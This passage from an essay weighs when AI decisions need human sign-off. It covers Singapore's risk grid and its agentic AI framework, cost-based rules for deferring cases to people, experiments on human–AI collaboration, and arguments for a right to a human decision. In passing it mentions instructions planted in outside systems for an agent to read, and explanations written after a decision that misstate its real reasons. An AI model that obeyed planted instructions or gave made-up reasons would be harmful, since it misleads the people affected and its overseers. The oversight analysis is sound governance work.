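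Severity can also be a reason for less human involvement. Callsign, a London company that supplies identity checks, told the PDPC that a bank might want less human intervention in corporate transactions than in retail ones, because disrupting a corporate customer's transaction could have serious consequences. Anyone using the grid should therefore grade the harm from a mistaken intervention as well as from a mistaken decision. Callsign's clients also consider operating costs and customer satisfaction, and either may lead them to reduce human involvement.

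### From whole tasks to single actions

The 2020 grid grades a whole task, which works badly for AI agents. A lending agent might read bank statements, email the applicant, update the customer's file and pay out the loan. Requiring approval for every step would waste time on the harmless ones, but with no approval at all the payment would go unchecked. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) therefore considers which of an agent's actions need approval. IMDA launched the framework in January and published an expanded version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

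IMDA keeps the two axes, now called impact and likelihood, and lists the factors that affect each. Impact depends on how much error the field tolerates, which data and systems the agent can reach, whether it can change them or only read them, and how easily someone can undo the changes. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to outside systems, where attackers may have planted instructions. The May version added two factors: agents from outside suppliers, which the deployer may be unable to inspect fully, and complex systems in which several agents interact.

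The organisation then sets checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person's approval. IMDA recommends them for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as payments or permanent deletion, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own, such as for purchases above a certain amount. IMDA also suggests that the system refuse an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable.

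Tencent, the Chinese technology company, applies this approach in CodeBuddy, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. A user can permanently approve a type of command for a project. CodeBuddy can still require approval for a command that looks suspicious, even if it matches a pattern the user has already approved.

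Dayos, which sells automation software, used the method on its own IT help desk. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. The scores produced three tiers:

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | password resets | act once the user confirms, with regular audits of a sample |
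| 30% | failed connections between systems | diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | security changes | nothing |

In the top tier, Dayos kept the agent out altogether instead of only requiring sign-off. None of the PDPC's three degrees of involvement matches this, because in all of them the AI system at least makes a recommendation. None of Dayos's three questions is about how likely the agent is to make a mistake, so probability, one of the two factors in the original grid, has little visible role in the tiers.

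A deployer can also reduce the possible harm without changing the number of reviewers. IMDA prefers limits that the agent cannot get around to instructions that it might ignore. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits. The lender could similarly set a standing rule that caps what its agent may pay out without approval. A task's place on the grid therefore depends partly on how the deployer designs the system.

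Grading actions one at a time can miss small errors that grow. IMDA warns that an agent may invent an inventory figure, and later steps may then order far too much stock. In the lender's case, reading a payslip changes nothing by itself, but if the agent misreads the applicant's income, the resulting request may look ordinary to the officer at the payment checkpoint. The lender should grade the reading by the payment that depends on it, or show the officer the payslip.

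### Autonomy that an agent earns

Risk grades can change as evidence about the agent builds up. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include human oversight among ten principles for managing agents, in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a 2026 statement of research priorities. They say that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer and more complex tasks, so people should instead make decisions at set points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. If the agent proves reliable, the deployer can relax the approvals, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

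GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, did something similar with coding agents. According to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the first phase covered only GovTech's own employees and low-risk systems, and excluded external tools. This limited the damage from any failure while GovTech built central logging and tested its safeguards for a wider rollout.

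The principle does not specify how much reliability is enough, and showing that errors are rare takes a very long record. If a system makes *n* decisions without an error, a standard statistical rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate at about 3/*n*, assuming that the cases are independent and the error rate is constant. After 300 correct decisions, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the lender would need about 30,000 consecutive decisions without an error. At 500 large loans a month, that would take five years, and an update to the model could make the earlier record irrelevant.

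Earned autonomy therefore works best for frequent actions that do little harm, such as password resets, where a deployer can quickly collect thousands of results and tolerate a few mistakes. The grid would probably have allowed automation for these actions anyway. A few months without a rare, severe error is weak evidence that the system won't make one. The lender can also count only the errors it notices, and most wrongful refusals stay hidden.

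### What the grid leaves out

In the opening example, the 500 largest files contained $100,000 of harm, but that is only the most that the officers could prevent. If they correct half of the system's errors, they prevent $50,000. If they correct one in twenty, they prevent $5,000. The expected benefit of reviewing a case, before counting the cost of review and any mistakes the reviewer adds, is

*p* × *h* × *c*

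where *p* is the probability that the system is wrong, *h* is the harm if it is, and *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects the error. The grid covers *p* and *h* but does not ask about *c*.

This matters a lot if *c* is low where *h* is high. Large loans tend to be complicated, and Irons and colleagues found that complexity makes a system's errors harder for a person to spot. Reviewers may also catch fewer errors when they have too much to approve. High severity is a good reason to spend money on protection, but a spending cap, a second source of income data or keeping AI out of the task may protect applicants better than an officer's approval.

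IMDA partly fills this gap for agents. It recommends that reviewers have enough expertise to judge what the agent does. The May version also advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. These are useful warning signs, but they don't measure *c*, since even a careful reviewer will rarely object to an agent that is almost never wrong.

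The grid also has no numbers on its axes. The PDPC leaves each organisation to define harm and calculate its probability and severity, because these vary by sector. Even within one lender, it is hard to separate low harm from high harm. Refusing someone $2,000 for a sofa does little harm, but an applicant refused $2,000 for a car repair may lose a job, and the two applications can look identical.

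Frameworks also differ on how much human involvement a low grade calls for. In the PDPC's shop example, low severity leads to no human involvement. Kandikatla and Radeljić assign low-risk systems to human supervision, in which a person monitors the system and can step in. Two lenders could therefore agree that small loans are low-risk and still choose different arrangements, each supported by a published framework.

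The organisation that assigns the grades also pays the reviewers, so it has a reason to grade low. It may also be honestly mistaken. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI, a Singapore group of researchers, data scientists and charity volunteers, raised this problem about the first edition in its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019). The group argued that even very experienced companies have struggled to foresee harms, which can arise from simple oversights. For example, a designer who assumes that everyone speaks English, Malay, Mandarin or Tamil may shut out people who speak none of them. The group wanted companies to consult the communities affected, who are more likely than the company's risk team to notice such a problem.

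Defenders of the grid can reply that it is only a first sorting. The PDPC says that probability and severity are not the only factors, and a single numerical boundary would make little sense for both a hospital and a clothes shop. This is a fair answer to the complaint about numbers. It also partly answers the complaint about *c*, because the PDPC's list of further factors includes whether human involvement would be "meaningful". The PDPC's examples concern speed and practicality, but a lender could reasonably read the word more broadly and test whether its officers catch known errors in large-loan files. If they catch very few, sign-off isn't meaningful for those loans, and the lender should look for another safeguard.

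## The view that measured accuracy and cost should decide

Another view is that the lender should measure how often its officers and its system are right, put a price on mistakes and on officers' time, and choose the cheapest arrangement. On this view, high stakes are a reason to use whichever decides more accurately, which may be the system.

### The threshold rule

Take a single application. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong decision, *k* the cost of a review, *h* the probability that the officer decides correctly (so *h* no longer means harm), and *c* the probability that the system decides correctly. If the system decides alone, mistakes cost (1 − *c*) × *L* on average. If an officer decides, the lender pays for the review and for the officer's own mistakes, which comes to *k* + (1 − *h*) × *L*. Review is therefore cheaper when

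*k* + (1 − *h*)*L* < (1 − *c*)*L*

Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives

*c* < *h* − *k*/*L*

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements.

Suppose a wrong decision costs €200, a review costs €8 and officers are right 92% of the time. Then *k*/*L* is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.88, so an officer should review any application on which the system is less than 88% confident. At 80% confidence, automation costs €40 in expected mistakes, while review costs €24, made up of the €8 fee and €16 in officers' expected mistakes. At 95% confidence, automation costs €10 and review still costs €24.

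| Cost of a mistake | Officers' accuracy | Send to an officer below |
|---|---|---|
| €200 | 92% | 88% |
| €2,000 | 92% | about 92% |
| €200 | 85% | 81% |
| €2,000 | 85% | about 85% |

Making mistakes ten times as expensive raises the threshold by less than four points, while a seven-point drop in the officers' accuracy lowers it by seven. However large *L* becomes, the threshold never rises above *h*. If the system is right on 95% of loans of some type and officers on 92%, the rule leaves those loans to the system even when a mistake would cost a million euros, whereas a risk grid would send them to an officer. An €8 review by these officers is never worthwhile when a mistake would cost less than about €8.70.

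*h* should be the officers' accuracy on the cases sent to them, not their overall accuracy. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that sending a group of cases to people raises accuracy only if the people are right more often than the system on those cases. Files that are hard for the system may be hard for officers too. If officers are right on 92% of all files but on only 75% of these, the threshold falls from 88% to 71%.

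### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose lending to someone who defaults costs a lender €2,000, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs €200. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the standard formula for the cut-off, which divides the cost of a false alarm (here, a needless refusal) by the sum of both costs. The system should therefore refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 200/2,200, or about 9%.

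The officer can also make either mistake. Under the cost formula in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, an €8 review pays for itself when the risk of default is between about 1.3% and 51%, assuming officers are right 92% of the time with good and bad payers alike. An applicant with a 2% risk therefore goes to an officer, even though the system is 98% sure they will repay. The system refuses an applicant with a 60% risk without a review, even though four in ten such applicants would have repaid, because an officer might wrongly approve one of the other six, which would cost the lender too much.

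The result depends heavily on whose losses the lender counts. If €200 is only the lender's lost profit, and a needless refusal costs €2,000 with the applicant's losses included, the system may refuse on its own only when the risk of default is above about 92%.

### A limited number of reviews

The lender may not have enough officers to follow the rule. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out how to allocate a fixed number of reviews when both kinds of mistake cost the same and reviewers are always right. If the system puts the probability of default at *p*, a review prevents an error with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. That probability is highest when *p* is 50%, so the lender should start with the applications closest to 50% and work outwards until the reviews run out. Each further review is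 worth less because the system was more likely to get that case right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that returns also diminish when reviewers make mistakes.

Suppose the rule sends 1,500 of the month's applications to officers, who have time for 500, and the system is 75% confident about the 500th. Reviewing that application saves (0.92 − 0.75) × €200, or €34, and costs €8. Reviewing the next one would save nearly as much, so the lender should hire more officers if further reviews would cost the same.

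If the loans differ in size, the lender should rank them by (*h* − *c*) × *L*. A loan with €2,000 at stake and 90% confidence scores €40, while one with €200 at stake and 70% confidence scores €44. A lender that reviewed its largest loans first would wrongly start with the €2,000 loan, though the difference is small.

### Accuracy after seeing the score

Officers who see the system's score may copy it, ignore it or put in less effort, so their accuracy depends on what the lender shows them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measure this accuracy directly as *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated score *x*, which is the AI's probability that the answer is "yes". The AI alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should decide the case alone when that probability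 exceeds *V*(*x*).

For example, when an AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, it is right 80% of the time if it answers "true". If people who see the 80% figure are right only 76% of the time, asking them lowers accuracy. This comparison leaves out the cost of review, but a lender could include it by subtracting *k*/*L* from *V*(*x*).

The method is useful because one set of measurements predicts the performance of many arrangements, including ones nobody has tried. It assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the signal conveys, so a score of 70% must have the same effect on accuracy whether it is a single estimate or an average over some cases at 50% and others at 90%.

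A perfectly rational person who saw the AI's score would never do worse than the AI, because they could always follow the score. Automation can therefore improve accuracy only where people use the score badly.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on true-or-false statements drawn from Wikipedia. They recruited participants online in the United States, paid them 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20, and gave them a link to a Google search. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, and had no internet access. The researchers calibrated its scores against the known answers.

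In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's score. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. But when the score was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than chance. People did better than the AI only when the score was between 0.33 and 0.69, and outside that range they would have done better by copying it.

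The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five arrangements. They then tested all five on 2,000 new people, who made 80,000 judgments.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its score | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its score | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
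| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad scores | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided, which took no human time. Selective automation was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's advice, and it took less than half the human time. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than full automation, so leaving some statements to people improved accuracy.

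Showing people the score on the uncertain cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. If the same were true of loan officers, a lender in Colorado could hide the scores on uncertain applications from them with almost no loss of accuracy. The state's presumption that a score influenced the decision would then probably not apply to those applications.

All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured result. The largest error was for people working without AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people, which slightly violates the method's main assumption. This matters little here because the main options ranked as predicted.

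People did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study of professional radiologists found the opposite pattern, so the cause may differ between experts and amateurs.

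Even a statistical model that combined the AI's score with each person's own estimate reached 75.3%, barely more than selective automation.

### The same people with a stronger model

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's scores on 5,000 of the statements with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. They kept the 2024 human accuracy curve, so the results for people are predictions rather than measurements from a new experiment.

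With web search, the new model alone is right 86.4% of the time. The best mix of AI and people is right 86.7% of the time and sends 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. When people decide every statement with the model's advice, they are right 83.0% of the time. Requiring human sign-off on every statement would therefore make this system less accurate and use the most human time.

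The small gain from the best mix may not be worth its cost. Before rounding, the gain is 0.4 points over all statements, or about 3 points on the statements that a person checks. If a mistake cost €200, as in the lender's example, each check would save about €6, less than the €8 it costs. With GPT-4o, each check would have saved about €10, so checking would have been worthwhile. These are averages, so with the newer model a check on a statement near 50% could still save more than it costs.

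Some of the answers counted as the model's errors are probably not errors. The researchers looked at 20 answers that disagreed with the official label and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. If that small sample is typical, the model's real accuracy could be as high as about 95%.

None of these percentages applies to loan officers, who have training and see documents that the AI may not have. A lender would need to measure its own officers' curve, and remeasure it when it changes how they work.

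### When better AI makes advice harmful

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens as an AI system improves while people keep using it in the same way. In the model, a person estimates a number, such as an applicant's future income, and the penalty grows with the square of the error. The person and the AI each have some clues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

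The person knows how reliable each source is but treats the two as independent when they are not, a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose a loan officer and the AI both expect an applicant to have a high income because both have read the same payslip showing high pay. The officer treats the AI's agreement as independent evidence and so, in effect, counts the payslip twice.

The main result is easier to follow with simple units. Let background knowledge and the officer's clues each be worth 1 unit of information, and let the AI's clues be worth *a* units. The expected costs are then:

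- officer alone: 1/2
- AI alone: 1/(1 + *a*)
- officer with the AI's advice: 1/(2 + *a*) + 2λ*a*/(2 + *a*)²

The last term is the cost of the overlap. It grows with λ, because more of the AI's advice is old news that the officer counts again. Comparing the second and third lines, the AI alone beats the officer with advice when

2λ*a*(1 + *a*) > 2 + *a*

The best arrangement depends on the overlap as well as on the AI's ability:

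| Overlap | Officer alone is best | Officer with advice is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | never | *a* below 2.6 | *a* above 2.6 |
| 67% | *a* below 0.7 | *a* between 0.7 and 1.1 | *a* above 1.1 |
| 85% | *a* below 1 | never | *a* above 1 |

Even a weak AI helps when the overlap is below 50%, but above that its advice does harm, because it adds little that is new and the officer gives it too much weight. When the overlap is above 75%, the lender should never combine officers with AI, and should switch from officers to automation once the AI knows more than they do.

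With an overlap of 25%, automation becomes best at *a* = 2.6. At that point the AI has only about 64% of the officer's clues, so the officer still has information that the AI lacks. The lender does better without the officer only because the officer combines the two sources badly. An officer who allowed for the overlap would always do at least as well as the AI, and in this model automation would never be best. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to allow for shared evidence, designing screens that separate new information from old, and training AI to predict what people miss.

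Correlation neglect is a less likely explanation for the fact-checking results, because the people's and the AI's assessments overlapped little in that experiment and the main problem was overconfidence. But both papers imply that automation improves accuracy only because people use advice imperfectly, which a lender could try to fix with better training. Cost would still be a reason to automate, since even an officer who uses advice perfectly costs €8 a file.

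### Uncertainty and the value of an opinion

A person's opinion on a case is valuable only if it might change the decision, so sending people the cases the system is least certain about can waste their time.

The lender in the earlier example refuses anyone with more than a 9% risk of default. If the system puts one applicant's risk at 50%, and an officer's opinion would move that to either 30% or 70%, the lender refuses either way, so the opinion is worth nothing. A second applicant has an 8% risk, and the officer's opinion would move it to 4% (with probability two-thirds) or 16% (with probability one-third). The lender would still approve at 4% but would refuse at 16%. With mistakes costing €2,000 and €200 as before, the opinion is worth about €51, even though the system was much less uncertain about this applicant.

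Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call this value "boundary regret", the average loss from sticking with the system's decision after hearing what the person thinks. They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using an AI classifier and past readings by five radiologists. They varied the penalties for the two errors while keeping the images, readings and classifier the same.

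When a false alarm and a missed disease were counted as equally bad, the readings that improved the predictions most also tended to be the most valuable for the decision. That link disappeared when a false alarm was counted as five times as bad as a missed disease. On average, in 97% of the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed most strongly, the reading had no estimated value because it would not have changed the decision.

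They then allowed review of only some of the images. With all errors weighted equally and 20% of the images reviewed, choosing images by the value of the opinion raised accuracy by 16.4 points, compared with 14.4 for choosing the most uncertain images and 7.6 for choosing at random. When a missed disease was given five times the weight, choosing by uncertainty again did worse, but ranking images by their distance from a cut-off adjusted for that weight did almost as well as the full method. A lender could get most of the benefit this way without predicting what each officer would say.

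For review to help, the reviewer must also be able to fix the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking a language model's outputs by the chance that they are wrong, whether a reviewer can act on them, their impact and the cost of review. In its test, this ranking nearly tied with a ranking by the chance of error alone on one measure and did better on another. The evidence is modest because the test assumed which types of error reviewers could fix.

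The lender can also send an officer only part of a file. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) choose the parts on which human judgement varies in ways that the AI fails to track and that help predict the outcome. The lender can correct a constant bias, such as always overstating income by 10%, without asking an officer. For conference papers split into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, human judgements on three aspects predicted the reviewers' overall score almost as well as judgements on all ten. An AI system extracted these human judgements from old reviews, so the gain in practice could be smaller. Still, having an officer check only whether a self-employed applicant's income will last costs less than having them reread the whole file, and a lower *k* makes review worthwhile in more cases.

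### Missing answers and changing conditions

All these methods depend on knowing which decisions were right. The lender never learns this about its refusals, and it learns about defaults only months later. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past records alone cannot solve this problem, because the same records are consistent with all of today's automated decisions being right or all of them being wrong. To judge today's decisions from past records, the lender has to assume some limit on how fast conditions change.

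Deng proposes auditing a random sample of automated cases. A group of cases stays automated only if its error rate, plus safety margins for chance and for the age of the evidence, is below a set limit. On a dataset of online card payments, with simulated audits and a three-day wait for results, people had to review 23% of all cases when 10% were audited. Auditing 5% raised their share to 27%, because there was too little evidence to justify automating more. Auditing 30% raised it to 38%, mostly because of the audits themselves.

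The assumed rate of change made a much bigger difference. The system could decide 84% of the payments if the error rate was assumed to stay constant, 53% if it might rise each day by 1% of the permitted limit, and none if it might rise by 5% a day. On a synthetic dataset of account applications, automation stayed at about 99% even with an allowance of 10% a month. No single allowance suits every organisation, but setting it too low is dangerous. In one simulation, assuming no change when the risk had risen led to unsafe automation in up to 99.96% of runs.

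A fraud analyst can investigate a payment, but the lender has to make test loans to find out whether its refusals were correct. If it approves 200 randomly chosen applicants it had refused, and 30% default at a loss of €2,000 each, it loses €120,000 and earns perhaps €28,000 from the rest. That is expensive for one measurement, though the lender could reduce the cost by testing only small loans.

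Supporters of measurement can fairly reply that sign-off has the same problem, since officers never learn which of their refusals were wrong either. The lender shouldn't try to solve it by scoring the system against officers' past decisions. That counts every officer decision as correct, so *h* becomes 100% and review looks better than it is.

### Confident mistakes

Poor calibration undermines the threshold rule without any visible sign. Suppose the system is right on only 80% of the cases it scores at 90%. The lender automates these cases because 90% is above the 88% threshold. The expected cost of mistakes is then €40 per case, while a review would have cost €24 in total.

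Agarwal and colleagues regard this as a minor obstacle, because anyone with a sample of scores and correct answers can recalibrate the system, and can repeat this if conditions change slowly. This works for loans that the lender made, but for applications it refused, the lender lacks the correct answers because it doesn't know whether those applicants would have repaid.

Recalibration also can't separate a right answer from a wrong one if both have the same score. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined language models' high-confidence errors on financial questions. When people reviewed 20% of the answers, selection based on the models' outputs caught only 7% to 25% of these errors, compared with about 20% expected from random selection. Probes that read the models' internal states caught 26% to 40%, but a lender that buys a closed system may not have access to those states. The lender should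 therefore spend part of its review budget on a random sample of confident cases, which the threshold rule would never select.

### Harms without a price

Some harms, such as a refusal that results from an applicant's ethnicity, are hard to express in euros. If the lender leaves them out of *L*, the rule counts them as zero. If the lender guesses a figure, the result may depend on that guess. Shah and colleagues warn that a wrong or contested set of costs will direct review away from some groups, and recommend checking which groups lose review.

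Lonkar suggests using monetary figures only where there is evidence for them, and adding pass-or-fail limits for critical errors. An average can hide such errors. Suppose the score for a document-reading system gives 90% of the weight to ordinary fields and 10% to account numbers. A system that reads every ordinary field correctly and every account number wrongly scores 90%, and beats one that reads 85% of both correctly. With a separate limit on wrong account numbers, the first system would fail.

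A lender could similarly refuse to automate any type of loan if the rate of wrongful refusals for one ethnic group was above a fixed limit. It would need to measure that rate, and to set the limit before seeing the results. Within the limit, it could still choose the cheapest arrangement. This is a sensible fix, but somebody has to choose the limit, and the choice can't be based on the cost calculation alone.

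Like *L*, limits of this kind still apply only to errors. Someone who believes people are owed a human decision will object to an automated refusal even when it is correct, and no value of *L* can represent that objection.

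## The view that some decisions must be made by a person

Suppose the lender's system quickly and cheaply refuses a loan to someone who would have defaulted. Several philosophers and legal scholars hold that a correct automated decision can still wrong the person it concerns, because a human decision has worth apart from its accuracy. Most of them write about courts, where someone's liberty may be at stake, and how far their arguments extend to loans or jobs is open to dispute.

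People who hold this view value different things about a human decision, so their arguments support different arrangements. Some support sign-off by a person, while others support only an appeal to a person, or a named manager who answers for the whole system.

### Being heard

A loan applicant often knows something that the lender never thought to ask about. Her income may have halved last year because she was nursing her father, and may have since recovered. If she can tell someone who understands what that means, the lender may avoid a mistake. On this view, she also has an interest in being heard even if the decision stays the same.

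Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms in courts draw their authority from patterns in whole populations, whereas the law has traditionally gained credibility by evaluating the individual carefully.

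Individual justice, taken literally, is hard to find anywhere. A loan officer who believes the story about the father does so partly because she has heard similar stories. The narrower claim that a person can respond to a fact nobody planned for is easier to defend. But a language model can read the applicant's letter too, so that advantage is shrinking, and the argument increasingly depends on whether it matters that a person hears the applicant.

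*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. For the lender, this suggests letting applicants appeal. An officer's sign-off may not give applicants a hearing at all, since the officer can check 10,000 recommendations conscientiously without hearing from any applicant. But an appeal must come early enough to be useful, and a hearing held after an eviction has lost most of its value to the tenant.

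### Reasons and answerability

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) argues that something would be missing if AI replaced appeal judges, even if its rulings matched the law. He begins with two doctors from Plato's *Laws* and compares machine learning to the one who treats slaves by trial and error and explains nothing. The other doctor treats free citizens, investigates the illness with the patient and prescribes nothing without consent.

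He says that respect for people's ability to weigh reasons and act on their own judgement would be missing. A court shows this respect partly by giving the losing side a justification that it can understand and challenge. An AI system's decision may have no available explanation, or one that only a specialist could follow. The explanation may also fail to justify the result. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies based on whether the picture contained snow, which is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf.

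Tasioulas's last worry about explanation is that reasons given after the fact may have played no part in the decision. He calls such reasons "fool's gold", and this worry is the most relevant to current systems because they write fluently. Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant because of an obscure pattern in her spending, and a language model then writes her a letter giving her high rent as the reason. Her rent may be high, and it might even be a good reason to refuse her, but it didn't affect the decision. If she moves somewhere cheaper and reapplies, she may get the same refusal.

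Eugene Volokh, a law professor whom Tasioulas quotes, thinks only the result matters. He would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. The lender's applicant has a practical objection, since she needs the true reason for the decision to know what to change.

Giving true reasons doesn't always require a person. Tasioulas allows that older, rule-based software might ease the problem, because its rules can be put in ordinary language. A lender that refuses everyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income can state the real reason without employing a loan officer. The argument therefore limits which system the lender may use more than how many people it may replace.

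Answerability requires a person. A human judge commits to following the law and to a particular ruling as correct under it, and the losing side can hold the judge to that. Tasioulas thinks people value this even when they believe the ruling is wrong, and that this is partly why they want their day in court even when they expect to lose. He thinks AI systems cannot make such commitments because they cannot consider whether to follow the law at all.

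Defenders of AI judges reply that people always choose the system, its training data and its use, and can answer for those choices. Tasioulas calls this point vitally important but says that answering for a system is different from standing behind one decision. The lender's credit director can explain why the lender uses the model and how often it errs, but she can't tell an applicant, "I looked at your case and I think we should refuse." If her explanation is enough, the lender can replace its officers and name her as the person accountable. But if applicants are owed a person who stands behind the decision in their own case, an officer must actually decide each one. Tasioulas does not say how much accuracy or speed this would be worth giving up.

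Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, add the requirement that those who judge be open to judgement themselves, as jurors are, since any juror could one day be a defendant. An AI judge is not at risk of being tried. They suggest that courts will be ready for robot judges when they have robot defendants. This argument supports sign-off, but only by someone who could be subject to the same kind of decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a means to other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if the aim is to prevent cruel sentences, a legislature could cap sentences.

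### Discretion and mercy

A borrower misses three payments after her child dies, and the lender's rules count that as a default. A person with authority could freeze the interest and wait. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that mercy of this kind is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

"Impossible" is probably too strong. Tasioulas points out that rules can include mercy, as when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a reason for leniency, and software could apply a rule like that. The lender could write one for bereavement, but not for every misfortune that might move a decent person to make an exception.

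Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, objects that mercy is a favour, so nobody can have a right to it. But a borrower could have a right to ask for mercy from someone with the power to grant it, without having a right to receive it. The lender would need to offer an appeal to a reviewer who may depart from the policy, because a reviewer who can only check whether the system applied the policy correctly cannot show mercy.

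### Respect

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that some decisions are so serious that leaving them to AI degrades the person affected, even if human experts would have reached the same result. Her examples include a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. Someone facing such a decision deserves to have it made and delivered by a person who appreciates what it means for their life. She adds that the people who hand over these decisions also lose something, because they stop exercising judgement and responsibility.

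The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* argues instead that power over someone's fate implies a higher rank, so an automated decision may suggest that machines rank above people. That worry seems weaker, since the organisation holds the power and the machine is its tool. It also points to a milder remedy, a right to opt out or to challenge the decision before a human.

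Susienka sets the strictest requirement of the views here. The person who decides must understand the case, accept responsibility and break the news, so an employee who reads out an automated refusal over the phone doesn't qualify. Few organisations could do this for every decision, and she would require it only for some high-stakes ones, which she wants the public to choose through open debate. She focuses on relationships that already carry duties of care, such as that between doctor and patient. Her argument probably doesn't cover an ordinary loan refusal, but repossessing a family's home is much closer to the cases she has in mind.

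### What human deciders are really like

All these arguments describe human deciders at their best. Huq, who writes about decisions by the state, considers a hurried official who assesses a welfare claimant in a few minutes, goes through her failings and perhaps takes a dislike to her. The claimant might find a machine less humiliating. Huq doubts that dignity favours human decisions in such mass systems.

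People are also inconsistent. Huq treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. One study he cites found that a defendant could receive six more months just for being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Tasioulas replies that departing from a rule adds inconsistency only when judges do so without good reason. That is true, but sentences that depend on which judge is assigned suggest that many judges do this.

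Huq thinks even a right limited to appeals harms some people. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and reviewers can't easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones. If a benefit goes to the wrong person, someone in need may go without it. When bad records cause a wrongful refusal, he would rather fix the records for everybody than hear one complaint.

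Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that also respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. But he also says that organisations should not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgement. This is a large concession because sentencing and many of Susienka's other cases involve moral judgement. The two sides may therefore disagree less about prisons and hospitals than about loans and benefits.

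Another objection is that requiring a person to decide can cause delay. Tasioulas himself reports court backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and a right to a human judge is worth little to someone who never reaches one. The harm from delay depends on what happens in the meantime. A worker waiting for a manager to decide on her dismissal still gets paid, but a jobless claimant waiting for benefits may get nothing. A benefits office could let the system grant claims at once and send only proposed refusals to people. Huq warns that if people review only one kind of result, their mistakes will also be unevenly distributed.

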